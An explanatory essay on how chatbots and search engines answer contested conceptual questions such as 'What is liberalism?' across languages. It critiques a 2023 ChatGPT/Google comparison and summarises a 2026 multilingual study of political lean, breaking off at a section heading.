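# Cultural and political bias in chatbot answers to conceptual questions, and how those answers compare with search results

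## What counts as bias in the answer to a conceptual question?

A conceptual question is about what an idea, ideology or religion is, or how people should judge it. Examples are "What is liberalism?", "What is Buddhism?" and "Is socialism a good idea?". People used to take such questions to encyclopedias, teachers and search engines, but many now ask chatbots. A chatbot is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that lets a person question a large language model (from here on, a model), the system that generates the text. The answer can change with the language and wording of the question. Researchers define bias in several different ways, and whether a given change counts as bias depends on the definition.

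### Contested concepts

Anyone can look up the answer to "What is the capital of Peru?", which is Lima. Bolivia is a messier case because its constitution names Sucre as the capital while the government sits in La Paz, but once a person knows both facts, there is little left to argue about. But two people who know all the same history can still disagree about the answer to "What is liberalism?"

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) compared two disputes about a picture. When people disagree about whether it is painted in oils, they mean the same thing by "oils", and one of them may be wrong because the paint may turn out to be tempera. People who disagree about whether the picture is a work of art may accept all the same physical facts about it but mean different things by "art". Gallie held that disputes about art, democracy, social justice and the Christian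 life are endless in this way, but that respectable arguments and evidence still sustain them.

Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. Applying the concept means crediting something with value. The thing valued has several parts, people can rank them in different orders of importance, and it can develop in ways nobody can predict. Each party also knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs. The last two conditions rule out cases where two groups use one word for unrelated things without noticing. All parties must trace their use back to a shared exemplar whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or improve what the exemplar achieved.

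For some people, for example, democracy primarily means that a majority can choose and remove governments, for others that every citizen has an equal chance of reaching political office, and for others that citizens take a continuous part in political life at all levels. Many people want all three but disagree about which comes first. Gallie thought that Western writers were confused when they treated the power to remove governments as an absolute requirement, because they were generalising from how democracy had taken root in the West. If that is right, even the order in which a definition lists the features of democracy favours one view over the others. Gallie also saw no general principle for deciding which use of such a concept is best.

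Liberalism was not one of Gallie's worked examples. It meets most of his conditions, but it fits one only loosely, since many people use "liberal" as an insult. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liberalism* (1996, revised February 2026) opens by stating that liberalism "is more than one thing", and it describes disagreement among liberals about liberty itself. Some define liberty as the absence of interference by other people, some as self-direction or the real power to act, and some as freedom from anyone's arbitrary power. The political theorist Duncan Bell, in *What Is Liberalism?* (2014), argues that people also conflate several kinds of answer. A prescriptive answer argues for the form of liberalism that people ought to accept, a comprehensive answer covers everything that has gone under the name, and an explanatory answer accounts for how liberalism came about. The bare question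 does not indicate which of these the person wants.

Many "What is X?" questions have none of these difficulties. Luo, Puett and Smith (2023), in *A "Perspectival" Mirror of the Elephant*, compared online sources in different languages and found that their accounts of technical terms such as "Jacobian matrix" hardly differed.

### How the tools produce an answer

A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of its training. The developer feeds it enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts it to improve its predictions of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, lists web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data among the ingredients, along with about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. At this stage the model picks up a concept such as liberalism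 from whatever patterns the text contains, without anyone telling it what the concept means.

In post-training, developers then show the model examples of good answers and reward it for some responses over others, so that it follows instructions, declines certain requests and handles disputes in a particular way. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic rewards its model, Claude, for traits such as discussing political issues without taking sides. The finished model writes its answer one token at a time, usually choosing each one with some randomness, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

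A conventional search engine returns ranked results, an ordered list of links to web pages, rather than writing an answer. It scores the pages in its index against the words of the query and other signals, which can include the query's language and the place it comes from. The order matters a great deal because few people look far down the list. Luo and colleagues cite an estimate by the company Chitika that sites on the first page of Google's results get 92% of the traffic from an average search.

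AI search combines a search engine with a language model. It retrieves pages much as a search engine does, then passes text from them to the model along with the question. The model writes an answer, often with links to the pages. Google's AI Overviews work this way. A slanted answer can come from the choice of pages, the way the model summarises them, or both.

### Four meanings of bias

In the book *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. A biased coin, for example, departs systematically from the record of a fair one. On this account, anyone who calls an answer biased must have some standard in mind. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that the account is too broad, and imagines a basketball referee who misapplies one rule in the same way against both teams. The referee departs from the rules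 systematically but favours nobody, so "incompetent" seems a better word than "biased". Likewise, if a chatbot gives the same wrong birth date for John Locke in every language, it would be confusing to call that error bias.

With conceptual questions, people who complain of bias usually have one of four things in mind.

The complaint may be about **unrepresentative sampling**. Any short answer or first page of results shows a selection of existing views, and that selection can be skewed. Luo and colleagues define language bias in this sense, as a systematic deviation from the range of topics and views that a platform holds, caused by the language of the query. Their example is an English image search for "wedding dress", which brings up mainly white Western gowns rather than a worldwide range of bridal dress. Measuring this kind of bias requires an inventory of existing views, which is hard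 to build. Luo and colleagues did not try to measure the gap between the results and everything available.

Even with an inventory, someone has to decide what a fair sample of it would be. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish covering the range of views that people hold from matching how common each view is, two aims that people often confuse. They also insist that researchers name the population whose views they are matching. The proportions of different views of Buddhism, for example, would be quite different among the world's Buddhists than on English-language websites.

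A model can also match a whole population's views while making large errors about groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two figures is wrong by 60 percentage points on each group, but its overall figure of 50% is still correct.

Some complaints are about **lean**, meaning that the answers consistently favour one side of a dispute. Measuring lean requires an axis, such as left to right, and a reference point on it. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, note that political scientists avoid the phrase "political bias" because it implies a departure from neutrality, which nobody has defined well. They placed 43 models on the same scales as members of the US Congress, Supreme Court justices and a national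 sample of American voters. This method lets a researcher say that a model is to the left of the median voter without calling the median voter neutral. The averages turned out to be a poor guide, because a model could take positions more liberal than those of strong Democrats on one issue and more conservative than those of strong Republicans on another, yet look moderate overall.

Researchers test for **inconsistency** by putting what looks like the same question to a model in two languages or wordings, such as English and Arabic or a curious tone and a hostile one, and comparing the answers. This requires no midpoint or inventory, but the two questions may not really be the same. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on liberalism describes an English tradition centred on religious toleration, government by consent and, especially, economic freedom, and a French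 one more closely tied to secularism and democracy. A model that stresses markets in English and secularism in French may be describing each tradition correctly. To judge inconsistency, researchers therefore also need a rule for which differences a change of language or wording ought to make. Studies that simply count differences in effect assume that it ought to make none.

The last complaint is about **unequal help** to opposing sides. It concerns tasks more than definitions, such as when people ask how to judge an idea or ask for the case for or against it. Anthropic tests for it with pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing points of view. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and a few bullet points for the other scores badly. Kelly calls this norm symmetry, the requirement to treat like cases alike, and testing it requires a pair of requests that really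 are alike. A request to defend liberalism and a request to defend socialism look like a fair pair, but the people who write the test have to judge whether a request to defend fascism belongs beside them. Symmetry is also a low bar in one respect, because a model that refuses both requests passes.

### One question, three definitions

These meanings come apart in practice. Take three invented answers to "What is liberalism?":

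- Definition A: "Liberalism is the belief that people are free when the state protects their property and their contracts and otherwise leaves them alone."
- Definition B: "Liberalism is the belief that people are free when the state secures the education and income they need to run their own lives."
- Definition C: "Liberalism is a tradition going back to John Locke that puts individual liberty first. Some liberals think free markets protect liberty best, and others think the state must also reduce inequality."

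Definitions A and B follow a division in the Stanford Encyclopedia. Classical or "old" liberals tie liberty to private property. "New" liberals, whose outlook took shape by the early twentieth century, came to think that property rights foster an unjust inequality of power.

Suppose a chatbot gives Definition A to everyone, in every language and however they phrase the question. Its answers are consistent, but they favour the market and leave out a large part of the liberal tradition.

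Suppose a chatbot gives Definition A, the market version, in English and Definition B in French. The chatbot is inconsistent, and a reader who asks in only one language sees only one definition. Averaging over the two languages hides this, because the average shows no lean and the sample includes both camps.

A chatbot that gives Definition C everywhere does better, because it is consistent and favours neither camp on markets. Its selection of views can still be criticised. Definition C omits republican liberty, the view that a person is unfree under another's arbitrary power even if that power is never used. It also omits the views of people who look at liberalism from outside, such as socialists, religious conservatives or critics of empire, some of whom would deny that liberals put liberty first at all. Even the mention of Locke, which looks harmless, reflects a particular way of telling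 the history. Bell traces how Anglo-American writers came to class Locke as a liberal as the word's meaning shifted between 1850 and 1950.

A researcher also can't tell from Definition C, or from the other definitions, how the same chatbot handles requests for help. It might write a vigorous essay defending free markets, but answer a request for a matching defence of the welfare state with a short summary hedged with warnings.

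### Why there is no agreed baseline

Adding what Definition C lacks would improve its coverage, but each addition requires a new decision about order, length and what to include. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, uses eight criteria for a neutral article, including that it present all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally and avoid exaggerating fringe views. These rules are sensible, but an editor must still decide which viewpoints are significant and which are fringe, and rival parties will decide that differently when the concept is contested.

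Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that AI cannot be completely neutral. They say that the moderate view between left and right is itself a political position, and that taking no position tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. They add that the ideal of neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance and civility, that favour some viewpoints over others. The point about moderates seems to me the most telling for conceptual questions, because the middle way in Definition C is recognisably the outlook of a particular kind of liberal.

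However, the argument does not imply that every answer is equally partial. Fisher and colleagues accept this, and they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree.

Public opinion does not supply the missing baseline either. Researchers often compare models with the zero point of a political questionnaire or the spread of answers in a survey, but Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, observe that nobody has argued that either is neutral. They propose asking people on opposing sides whether they approve of an answer, and looking for answers with high and roughly equal approval from both. They tested this on 20 American policy disputes, such as abortion and gun control, where a survey question can separate supporters from opponents. "What is Buddhism?" has no ready-made sides. The definition extends to more than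 two groups, but someone would first have to choose them, and an answer selected by polling Thai monks, Californian meditators and Chinese officials would differ from one selected by polling American undergraduates.

Gallie argued that, because no principle decides between rival uses of an essentially contested concept, people who recognise that a concept is contested in this way should treat rival uses as a permanent source of criticism of their own. By that standard, a chatbot falls short if it offers either Definition A or Definition B as though no other existed.

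## What did the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT and Google across languages find?

Luo and colleagues found that Google's ranked results for "Buddhism" and "liberalism" changed a great deal with the language of the search, whereas ChatGPT gave nearly the same answer in every language. They thought ChatGPT presented an Anglo-American account to everyone as the truth, and that this was more dangerous than Google's variation. The study began as a student project in a Harvard data science course in spring 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It appeared as a long preprint in March 2023 and as a shorter article in the magazine *ACM Queue* in 2024. The evidence about Google is fairly strong, but the evidence about ChatGPT is a small set of answers that the researchers collected by hand and read informally.

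### How the researchers collected the results

Luo and colleagues chose 13 common English search terms about Buddhism. Some were broad, such as "Buddhism" and "Buddhist philosophy", some concerned doctrine or scripture, such as "karma in Buddhism" and "Lotus Sutra", and some named people, such as the Dalai Lama. To see whether the pattern went beyond Buddhism, they added political ideologies (liberalism, Marxism), historical events and movements (colonization, the Cultural Revolution) and countries (Iran, Russia, America).

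The published article lists 12 languages: English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai and Nepali. The preprint describes eight translations of the Buddhism terms and 14 translations of the other terms.

For each term, the researchers recorded the titles of the top 50 Google results and the top 35 YouTube videos, and read the Wikipedia article in each language. They set the location of every search to the United States. They considered matching the location to the language, such as Japan for Japanese terms, but expected their American IP address to influence the results anyway. The study therefore describes what people in the US see when they search in different languages, which may differ from what people see in Hanoi or Bangkok.

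The researchers typed their questions in by hand because ChatGPT had no programming interface at the time. They used two versions of it. The version on OpenAI's website, dated February 13, 2023, answered from its training without looking anything up. The version built into Microsoft's Bing search engine, which they used on March 1, 2023, searched the web and cited pages, making it an early form of AI search. They put "What is" or "Who is" in front of each term and repeated each question five times, in a new chat window each time.

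They then translated everything into English with Google Translate and corrected the translations by hand, since Buddhist terminology often defeats the software.

### How they scored similarity

To compare the search results in two languages, the researchers measured how much vocabulary the titles shared. For each search term, they treated all the translated titles from one language as a single document. They then gave every word in the document a weight known as TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency:

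weight = f × log(N / n)

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents (one per language), and n is the number of documents that contain the word. A word that appears in every document gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is zero. A word that is frequent in one language's titles and absent from the others gets a high weight.

The weights turn each document into a list of numbers, with one number for every word in the whole collection. Cosine similarity compares two such lists, a and b:

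similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + …) / (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The score is 1 if the two documents use their weighted words in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no weighted words in common.

Take some invented titles, already translated into English. The English search returns "Buddhism and meditation" and "Buddhism: meditation and philosophy". The French search returns "Buddhism and philosophy" and "Buddhism: philosophy and meditation". The Vietnamese search returns "Buddhism and offerings" and "Buddhism: offerings and prayer". Ignoring "and", the counts and the values of log(N / n) are:

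| Word | English | French | Vietnamese | log(N / n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buddhism | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| meditation | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| philosophy | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.41 |
| offerings | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.10 |
| prayer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 |

"Buddhism" doesn't count toward the similarity because all three documents contain it. The English and French documents share their two remaining words, but in different proportions, so their similarity is 0.8. The English and Vietnamese documents have no other words in common, so their similarity is 0.

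The researchers' software probably gave different numbers from this formula. They used a function from scikit-learn, a free programming library. By default, it smooths the weights as if there were one extra document containing every word, according to the documentation page *sklearn.feature extraction.text.TfidfTransformer*. A word found in every document keeps a weight of 1 per appearance instead of 0, as a worked example in the mailing-list post *The exact formula used to compute the tf-idf* shows. The default formula is f × (log((1 + N) / (1 + n)) + 1). With it, the English and Vietnamese titles above score 0.27, even though the only word they share is the search term. If Luo and colleagues kept the default, the word "Buddhism" will have pushed up every score in their "Buddhism" comparison.

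The paper treats its similarity scores only as rough comparisons, because one unusually frequent word can raise a language's similarity to all the others. For example, if French scored 0.68 against English and German scored 0.66, the two would count as about equally similar to English.

The method also does not detect opinions. "The case for liberalism" and "The case against liberalism" would score as nearly identical, while two titles that make the same point in different words could score zero. Luo and colleagues chose it over more sophisticated language models because it is simple and does not introduce a trained model's biases. They did not score tone or attitude, so anything they report about positive or negative views comes from their own reading of the results.

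### What Google returned

Search results for "Buddhism" covered the religion's history and basic beliefs in every language, but otherwise differed. The English results included retreat centres and educational sites such as history.com, while the French and German ones tended to come from encyclopedias and institutions. The Chinese results included government websites setting out how monasteries should operate. Many Vietnamese results came from Buddhist organisations, some of which argued that Buddhism is as practical as science. One Thai result was a Facebook page explaining how Buddhism differs from "ghost religion".

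The European languages formed a cluster, with similarity scores of around 0.6, while the Asian languages did not. Although the researchers often contrast European with Asian results, their scores don't support the idea of a single Asian picture of Buddhism.

The results for "Karma in Buddhism" differed more sharply. The European results mostly defined karma or explained the theory, while the Asian ones also told people what to do about it. Eight of the ten results on the first Vietnamese page explained how to eliminate, resolve or neutralise karma. A Chinese article used the law of karma to explain why a pious and kind-hearted grandmother had been in a car accident. There were practical pages in English too, such as "18 Ways to Create Good Karma", but Google ranked them on about the fifteenth page. I find this the most useful detail in the search results because it shows that the contrast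 depended on how Google ranked pages as well as on which pages existed.

Translation may account for part of the contrast, though, because the queries didn't mean the same thing in each language. The French query was "bouddhisme karmique", which means "karmic Buddhism" and is an odd phrase to search for. The Chinese query used the ordinary words for cause and effect. For "Buddhist meditation", the Japanese query was just the word for meditation.

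The Nobel Prize website's biography of the Dalai Lama appeared on the first page of search results in English, French and German, but never in Chinese, because the site had no Chinese version. Many of the Chinese results came from sites under Chinese government control and dwelt on the Dalai Lama's political conflict with Beijing. The differences between languages did not always favour English readers. Chögyam Trungpa, a Tibetan teacher who attracted many Western students in the 1970s, had a reputation for alcoholism and promiscuity. The Chinese results described this at length, while the English ones concentrated on Trungpa's books and meditation centres.

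The researchers found hardly any criticism in the English results for "liberalism", and no mention of neoliberalism, a usually unflattering name for the free-market policies that spread in the 1980s. The French, German, Italian and Spanish results each included a few critical articles. These discussed the downsides of liberalism according to the preprint, but of "neoliberalism" according to the published article. In nearly all the Asian languages, at least one result discussed neoliberalism. The title of one Chinese result was a question about the part neoliberalism had played in Britain's industrial decline.

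Some of the examples do not fit the labels the researchers gave them. Their French example of criticism is a page titled "Liberalism: Do away with clichés and misconceptions", which sounds like a defence and comes from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal organisation. They also list a news article called "Why are many Hindus eschewing liberalism?" among the English pages that support liberalism.

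Their main Vietnamese example is weaker still. They cite a page that defines liberalism as an ideology that "doubts and challenges the use of political power", and contrast this with the English emphasis on rights, freedom and equality. But the page's author is Clark Ruper, an American libertarian, and the reference list also gives an English title, *Why liberty*. The website's name means "free market", and the Vietnamese title refers to "individual liberalism", a way of saying "libertarianism". So the page that the researchers treat as a Vietnamese view of liberalism looks very much like a translation of an American essay on libertarianism.

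None of this overturns the general finding that the fifty English titles and fifty Chinese titles clearly gave readers different material on these subjects. But finding neoliberalism in "at least one" page out of fifty is a modest result, and Luo later made a stronger claim. In a 2024 Harvard Gazette interview, *The answer to your search may depend on where you live*, Luo said that the top Chinese results on liberalism tended to be negative and frequently connected it to neoliberalism.

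Results for "Jacobian matrix", "automatic differentiation" and "hidden Markov chain" hardly varied across languages. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the terms being fairly new, having fixed definitions, and being written about mostly by specialists. Results for older scientific terms varied more. English results for "solar system" were about astronomy, while Chinese ones included pieces about childhood dreams of space and Vietnamese ones included solar panels and solar water heaters. The Vietnamese results seem to reflect an ambiguous phrase more than a cultural difference, since an English-speaking electrician might also call a set of panels a solar system.

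### What the two versions of ChatGPT answered

ChatGPT without web access gave almost identical answers to "Who is Amitabha Buddha?" in every language. It described Amitabha as part of the Pure Land tradition of Mahayana Buddhism, much as Google's English results did. Chinese search results included instructions for chanting Amitabha's name, but ChatGPT left these out even in Chinese. When the researchers asked for a Buddhist story about karma, ChatGPT invented one that changed little between languages except for the character's name. In Chinese, the character had a Chinese name, but the story had no Confucian ideas or Chinese historical setting.

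The Bing version searched pages in the prompting language by default, and its answers tended to follow the same structure but differ in a few words. For example, it called Buddhism "a religion and philosophy" in English and "an atheist religion" in Thai. The researchers give only a translation of the Thai answer. If the original word meant "non-theistic", a common description of Buddhism, the two answers are closer in meaning than they look.

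"What is liberalism?" is the best example for comparing the tools, because the researchers report results for all three in three languages:

| Language | Google's ranked results | ChatGPT without web access | ChatGPT in Bing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Individual rights, freedom, equality, and little government interference with companies | Individual liberty, equality and freedom | Individual rights, liberty, consent of the governed, and political and legal equality |
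| Chinese | Limits on government power; some discussion of neoliberalism | Same as in English | Freedom of thought, rights, property and equality, with limits on government power |
| Vietnamese | Doubts about political power; some discussion of neoliberalism | Same as in English | Freedom and equality, with opposition to state intervention in personal and economic life |

Luo and colleagues conclude that the Bing version stayed close to the local search results, while the other version gave everyone the Anglo-American definition of liberalism. As evidence for the second claim, they note that this definition left out limits on government power, which appeared in the Chinese and Vietnamese results. But they also report that the top English websites described liberalism in terms of minimal government interference. Limits on government power are therefore a standard part of Anglo-American liberalism,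 and omitting them can't show that the answer was Anglo-American.

Bing's answers also did not fully match Google's results. Bing's English answer listed neoliberalism as a type of liberalism, alongside classical and social liberalism, but the researchers found no mention of neoliberalism in Google's top English results.

The answers on "individualism" and "collectivism" followed a similar pattern. ChatGPT without web access gave the same answers in every language. On individualism, the Bing version emphasized the moral worth of the individual and freedom of thought in English, but personal interest in Chinese. It linked collectivism to collective ownership of land and factories in English, and to the common good in Chinese and Vietnamese. Its Chinese and Vietnamese answers on individualism also cited the English Wikipedia article, while its English answers never cited the Chinese or Vietnamese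 articles. Luo and colleagues took this to mean that English speakers were the most confined to their own views.

They also tried to make the Bing version search in a language other than the prompting language, and the preprint reports that it drew on English sources in all four cases. The individual cases are weaker evidence than that count suggests. When they asked in English for a story from Chinese websites, Bing cited only pages in English, which is a clear failure. When they asked for a story from the Chinese site Baidu, the first page it cited came from Baidu. In the third case they asked in Chinese for stories from English websites, so citing English pages was correct. In the fourth they asked in Chinese after a conversation in English, and got a mixture. The published article omits the count and says that success "varied greatly".

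### Wikipedia and YouTube

The different language editions of Wikipedia had a similar, neutral tone but covered different things. On liberalism, the English article had a long section on Keynesian economics, the French one traced the idea from antiquity and featured Montesquieu and Tocqueville, the Italian one discussed Christianity at length, and the Hebrew one had a section on Zionism. Luo and colleagues suggest that coverage differs because editors rarely cite sources in other languages, but they admit that chance also plays a part. For example, the French article on Buddhism examines at length whether it is a religion or a philosophy, while the English and German articles give the question little space, even though English and German scholars debate it too.

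Bayer (2023) reviewed the preprint in *Language bias*, an article for Wikipedia's community newspaper, *The Signpost*, and objected that this part of the study was almost entirely qualitative and that the researchers had plainly not chosen the articles at random. The preprint also omitted earlier work, including the Wikipedia Diversity Observatory, which has data on topic coverage in more than 300 languages. The published article does cite an earlier comparison of articles on the Holocaust in English, Hebrew and Polish.

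Differences between Wikipedia's language editions also matter for AI search. When the researchers asked the Bing version about liberalism, the first source in each language was that language's Wikipedia, so an editor's choice of topics could end up in the chatbot's answer.

YouTube results varied the most across languages. English videos on Buddhism showed monks teaching people how to calm the mind, while Vietnamese ones showed volunteers from Buddhist charities. A popular Japanese video on the differences between Buddhist schools covered only Japanese schools. On liberalism, French videos often brought up neoliberalism, English ones contrasted liberals with conservatives, and Russian ones discussed how liberals had destroyed Russia.

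### How well the evidence supports the conclusions

The finding about search does not depend much on the similarity scores, because a page of Chinese government policy plainly differs from a page advertising a meditation retreat. The scores are a rough check. They compare only titles, so two pages that say opposite things could still score as similar. Machine translation adds noise, probably more for Thai or Nepali than for French. The researchers also had no benchmark, such as the score for two English searches with slightly different wording, to show how much results vary within one language.

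This variation is less clearly a fault. Most people can't read results in a language they don't know, so a search engine has an obvious reason to favour pages in the language of the query. Luo accepted this in the Harvard Gazette interview, but called the language filter an algorithmic choice that machine translation might now make unnecessary. Luo also suggested that Google's AI Overviews could gather views from pages in many languages and translate them for the reader. In the preprint, the researchers had made a similar proposal for ordinary search, where Google would translate the query, rank pages from many languages together and label each with its original language. They saw a risk that speakers of smaller languages might then end up reading mostly translated English pages.

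The comparison with ChatGPT has a more basic problem. The researchers gave Google a bare term and looked at 50 titles, but gave ChatGPT a "What is" question and looked at one short answer. A "What is" question calls for a definition, so the answer is unlikely to mention retreat centres, charities or advice on neutralising karma. Some of the difference between the tools may therefore come from how the researchers worded the queries. A fairer test would have put "What is Buddhism?" to both and compared ChatGPT's answer with the text of Google's top pages.

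The researchers calculated no similarity scores for ChatGPT, which they say was because it had no programming interface and could give slightly different answers to the same question. But that variation is a reason to measure similarity. They had five answers per question in each language, so they could have checked whether answers in two languages differed more than two answers in the same language. They do not report how much the five answers varied, and "almost identical" is their own judgement.

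Even if ChatGPT gave the same answers in every language, those answers would not necessarily be Anglo-American. Luo and colleagues argue that ChatGPT "thinks" in English because its training data is mostly English, and they cite an article estimating that English made up over 90% of the data for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. They also asked ChatGPT whether its training data was mostly English, and it agreed, but a model's account of its own training is weak evidence. The bigger problem is that English text doesn't necessarily express Anglo-American opinion. In their own Wikipedia comparison, for example, the English article on Buddhist meditation covered Indian, East Asian and Tibetan traditions, while the Chinese article covered only Chinese Buddhism.

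The study also gets a basic fact about Buddhism wrong. A footnote in the preprint states that Buddhism in Vietnam, as in Thailand, is primarily Theravada, the older school dominant in Sri Lanka and most of mainland Southeast Asia. Vietnam's main tradition is actually Mahayana, the branch also found in China and Japan. The US State Department's *2021 Report on International Religious Freedom* describes Mahayana as dominant among Vietnam's Kinh majority and puts Theravada Buddhists at about 1% of the population, almost all ethnic Khmer. The preprint itself calls the Vietnamese monk Thich Nhat Hanh a Zen Buddhist, and Zen is a Mahayana school.

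The published article keeps the mistake, saying that Vietnam primarily follows the same tradition as Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Laos. The researchers use this claim to explain why Vietnamese search results included legends of the Buddha's birth, and why Vietnamese Wikipedia covered Buddhism in neighbouring countries. Those observations may still be right, but the explanation is wrong. The mistake is worrying because the study relies heavily on the researchers' judgement of what is typical of each culture.

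The study covers only a few answers from two early versions of ChatGPT, both long superseded. Researchers have since put much larger sets of questions to newer models in several languages. In July 2024, Luo made a broader claim, telling the Harvard Gazette that current large language models "always follow the Anglo-American perspectives by default". But the study had tested only ChatGPT, and the Bing version had given different answers in different languages.

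## Do models take different political positions in different languages?

Most researchers who have looked for political differences between languages have found them. For example, models write more favourably about Xi Jinping's approach to governance in Chinese than in English. But the differences vary by topic, and they are small compared with those that come from rewording a request within one language. One careful study of five Western European languages found hardly any differences. Researchers seem to get different results mainly because they measure political positions differently.

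This research is on a much larger scale than Luo and colleagues' comparison, but the researchers ask models to write about political issues, or to agree or disagree with political statements. None of them asks "What is liberalism?", so their results are only indirect evidence of how models answer conceptual questions.

### Placing a neutral text between two sides

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of language, model and topic, using passages that 11 models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages. The models came from nine developers in the United States, Canada, France, China and South Korea, and the topics included democracy, gender, immigration and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, which the researchers call a cell, they asked for ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten neutral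 ones. This produced about 74,000 passages across 2,464 cells.

Each request combines short fixed phrases. One request for a supportive passage is "Write a news article about climate change focusing on mitigation, supporting environmental policies." Changing "supporting" to "opposing" makes it a request for the other side, and changing it to "regarding" makes it neutral. The ten requests in each group differ in genre, aspect of the topic and the exact word for the stance.

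The next step was to find out where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. An embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, processed every passage. For each cell, the researchers then fitted a probe to the 20 argued passages. The probe is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for telling two groups apart. It gives each number in the list a weight, so that the weighted sum z is high for passages on the "for" side and low for those on the "against" side. They applied the same weights to the neutral passages and converted each sum into a score between −1 (against) and +1 (for):

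score = 2 / (1 + e^(−z)) − 1

The average score of the neutral passages is the cell's neutral point.

Take an invented example in which each passage about immigration becomes only two numbers. One is higher when the passage dwells on jobs that migrants fill, and the other is higher when it dwells on pressure on housing. (The numbers in a real list have no such tidy meanings.) Suppose the probe learns to take the first number and subtract the second:

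| English passage | Jobs | Housing | z | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case for | 3 | 1 | +2 | +0.76 |
| Case against | 1 | 3 | −2 | −0.76 |
| Neutral passage 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 | +0.46 |
| Neutral passage 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The English neutral point is the average of the last two scores, +0.23. The same model also writes the cases for and against immigration and two neutral passages in French. A separate French probe scores the neutral passages 0 and −0.46, so the French neutral point is −0.23. The model's neutral writing is therefore closer to its own case against immigration in French than in English.

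Amayuelas and colleagues did this with three embedding models, put the results on a common scale and averaged them. The method doesn't need a neutral baseline, so nobody had to decide where the political centre lies.

But the neutral point is relative to the model's own arguments, so it can move even when the neutral text stays the same. If a model's French case against immigration were unusually mild, the same neutral text would be closer to it. The method also misses any slant shared by all of a model's writing on a topic, such as an argument left out of its case for, its case against and its neutral text.

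### How much of the variation comes from language

Amayuelas and colleagues then asked what makes the neutral scores vary. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, and statisticians can divide it among possible sources. Here is how they divided it:

| Source of variation | Share of all variance |
| --- | --- |
| Differences among the ten neutral passages within a cell | 88.0% |
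| Language in combination with topic | 6.4% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% |
| Language alone | 1.0% |
| Model, alone and in every combination | 1.4% |

All rows below the first are systematic variance, which makes up 12% of the total variance. The two language rows add up to 7.4% of the total, or 62% of the systematic variance. Topic alone accounts for 26% of the systematic variance, and everything involving the model accounts for 12%. These shares are the basis for the researchers' main claim that the prompting language matters about five times as much as the choice of model.

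The method partly explains the result of the comparison with models. Each model supplies its own two sides, which removes many of the differences between models before they are compared.

The 88% matters more for anyone reading a single answer. The ten neutral passages in a cell respond to ten different requests, so most of this variation comes from the wording of the requests. When the researchers removed the randomness from five models' word choice, the figure for those models barely changed, from 87.3% to 86.8%. If someone requests one neutral article in Thai and one in English, the difference between them will therefore mostly reflect how each request was phrased. The effect of language shows only in averages over many passages. Ten passages are too few to say where any one model stands on one topic in one language, and the researchers make no such claims.

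### Why no language is conservative on everything

The table shows neutral points for five of the languages, averaged over all 11 models. Each figure is relative to the average for that topic across all 16 languages. A plus sign means that the neutral passages fall closer to the case for the position than average.

| Position | English | French | Arabic | Japanese | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
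| Democratic governance | +0.52 | −0.25 | +0.71 | −0.96 | +0.05 |
| Gender policies | +0.23 | +0.33 | +0.30 | −0.40 | +0.10 |
| Migration | −0.45 | +0.47 | +0.43 | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| Environmental policies | +0.28 | −0.15 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Urban mobility (public transport) | −0.23 | +0.31 | +0.06 | +0.18 | +0.81 |

English answers look more right-wing than French ones on migration but more left-wing on environmental policies. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the language depends on the topic. Language in combination with topic accounts for 6.4% of the variance, while language alone, which would capture a lean that was the same on every topic, accounts for only 1%. Averaged over all 14 topics, English (−0.05) and French (+0.04) are nearly equal. A developer therefore can't correct the French answers by shifting them all slightly to the right.

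The variance figures don't quite prove that no language is uniformly conservative, though, because "for" means support for migration on one topic and for defence operations on another. A language that was conservative on everything would get a minus on migration and a plus on defence, which would also look like an interaction. The figures for individual topics are better evidence. In Thai, the neutral passages fall towards the case against gender policies and migration, which looks conservative, but also towards the case against defence operations, national identity and religion. In Russian, they fall towards the case for gender policies and migration, but also for defence operations and religion.

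Language explained the most variance on democracy (11.4%) and gender (11.2%), compared with only 2.8% on renewable energy. The democracy result is the most relevant to conceptual questions, although the models were writing articles and reports about matters such as elections and the rule of law, not defining the word "democracy".

The pattern doesn't obviously follow public opinion either. On the 11 topics where they could make the comparison, Amayuelas and colleagues found no reliable match with the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. But with only 16 languages, they could easily have missed a modest match. Spanish and Russian had the most similar profiles.

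### Could the translations be responsible?
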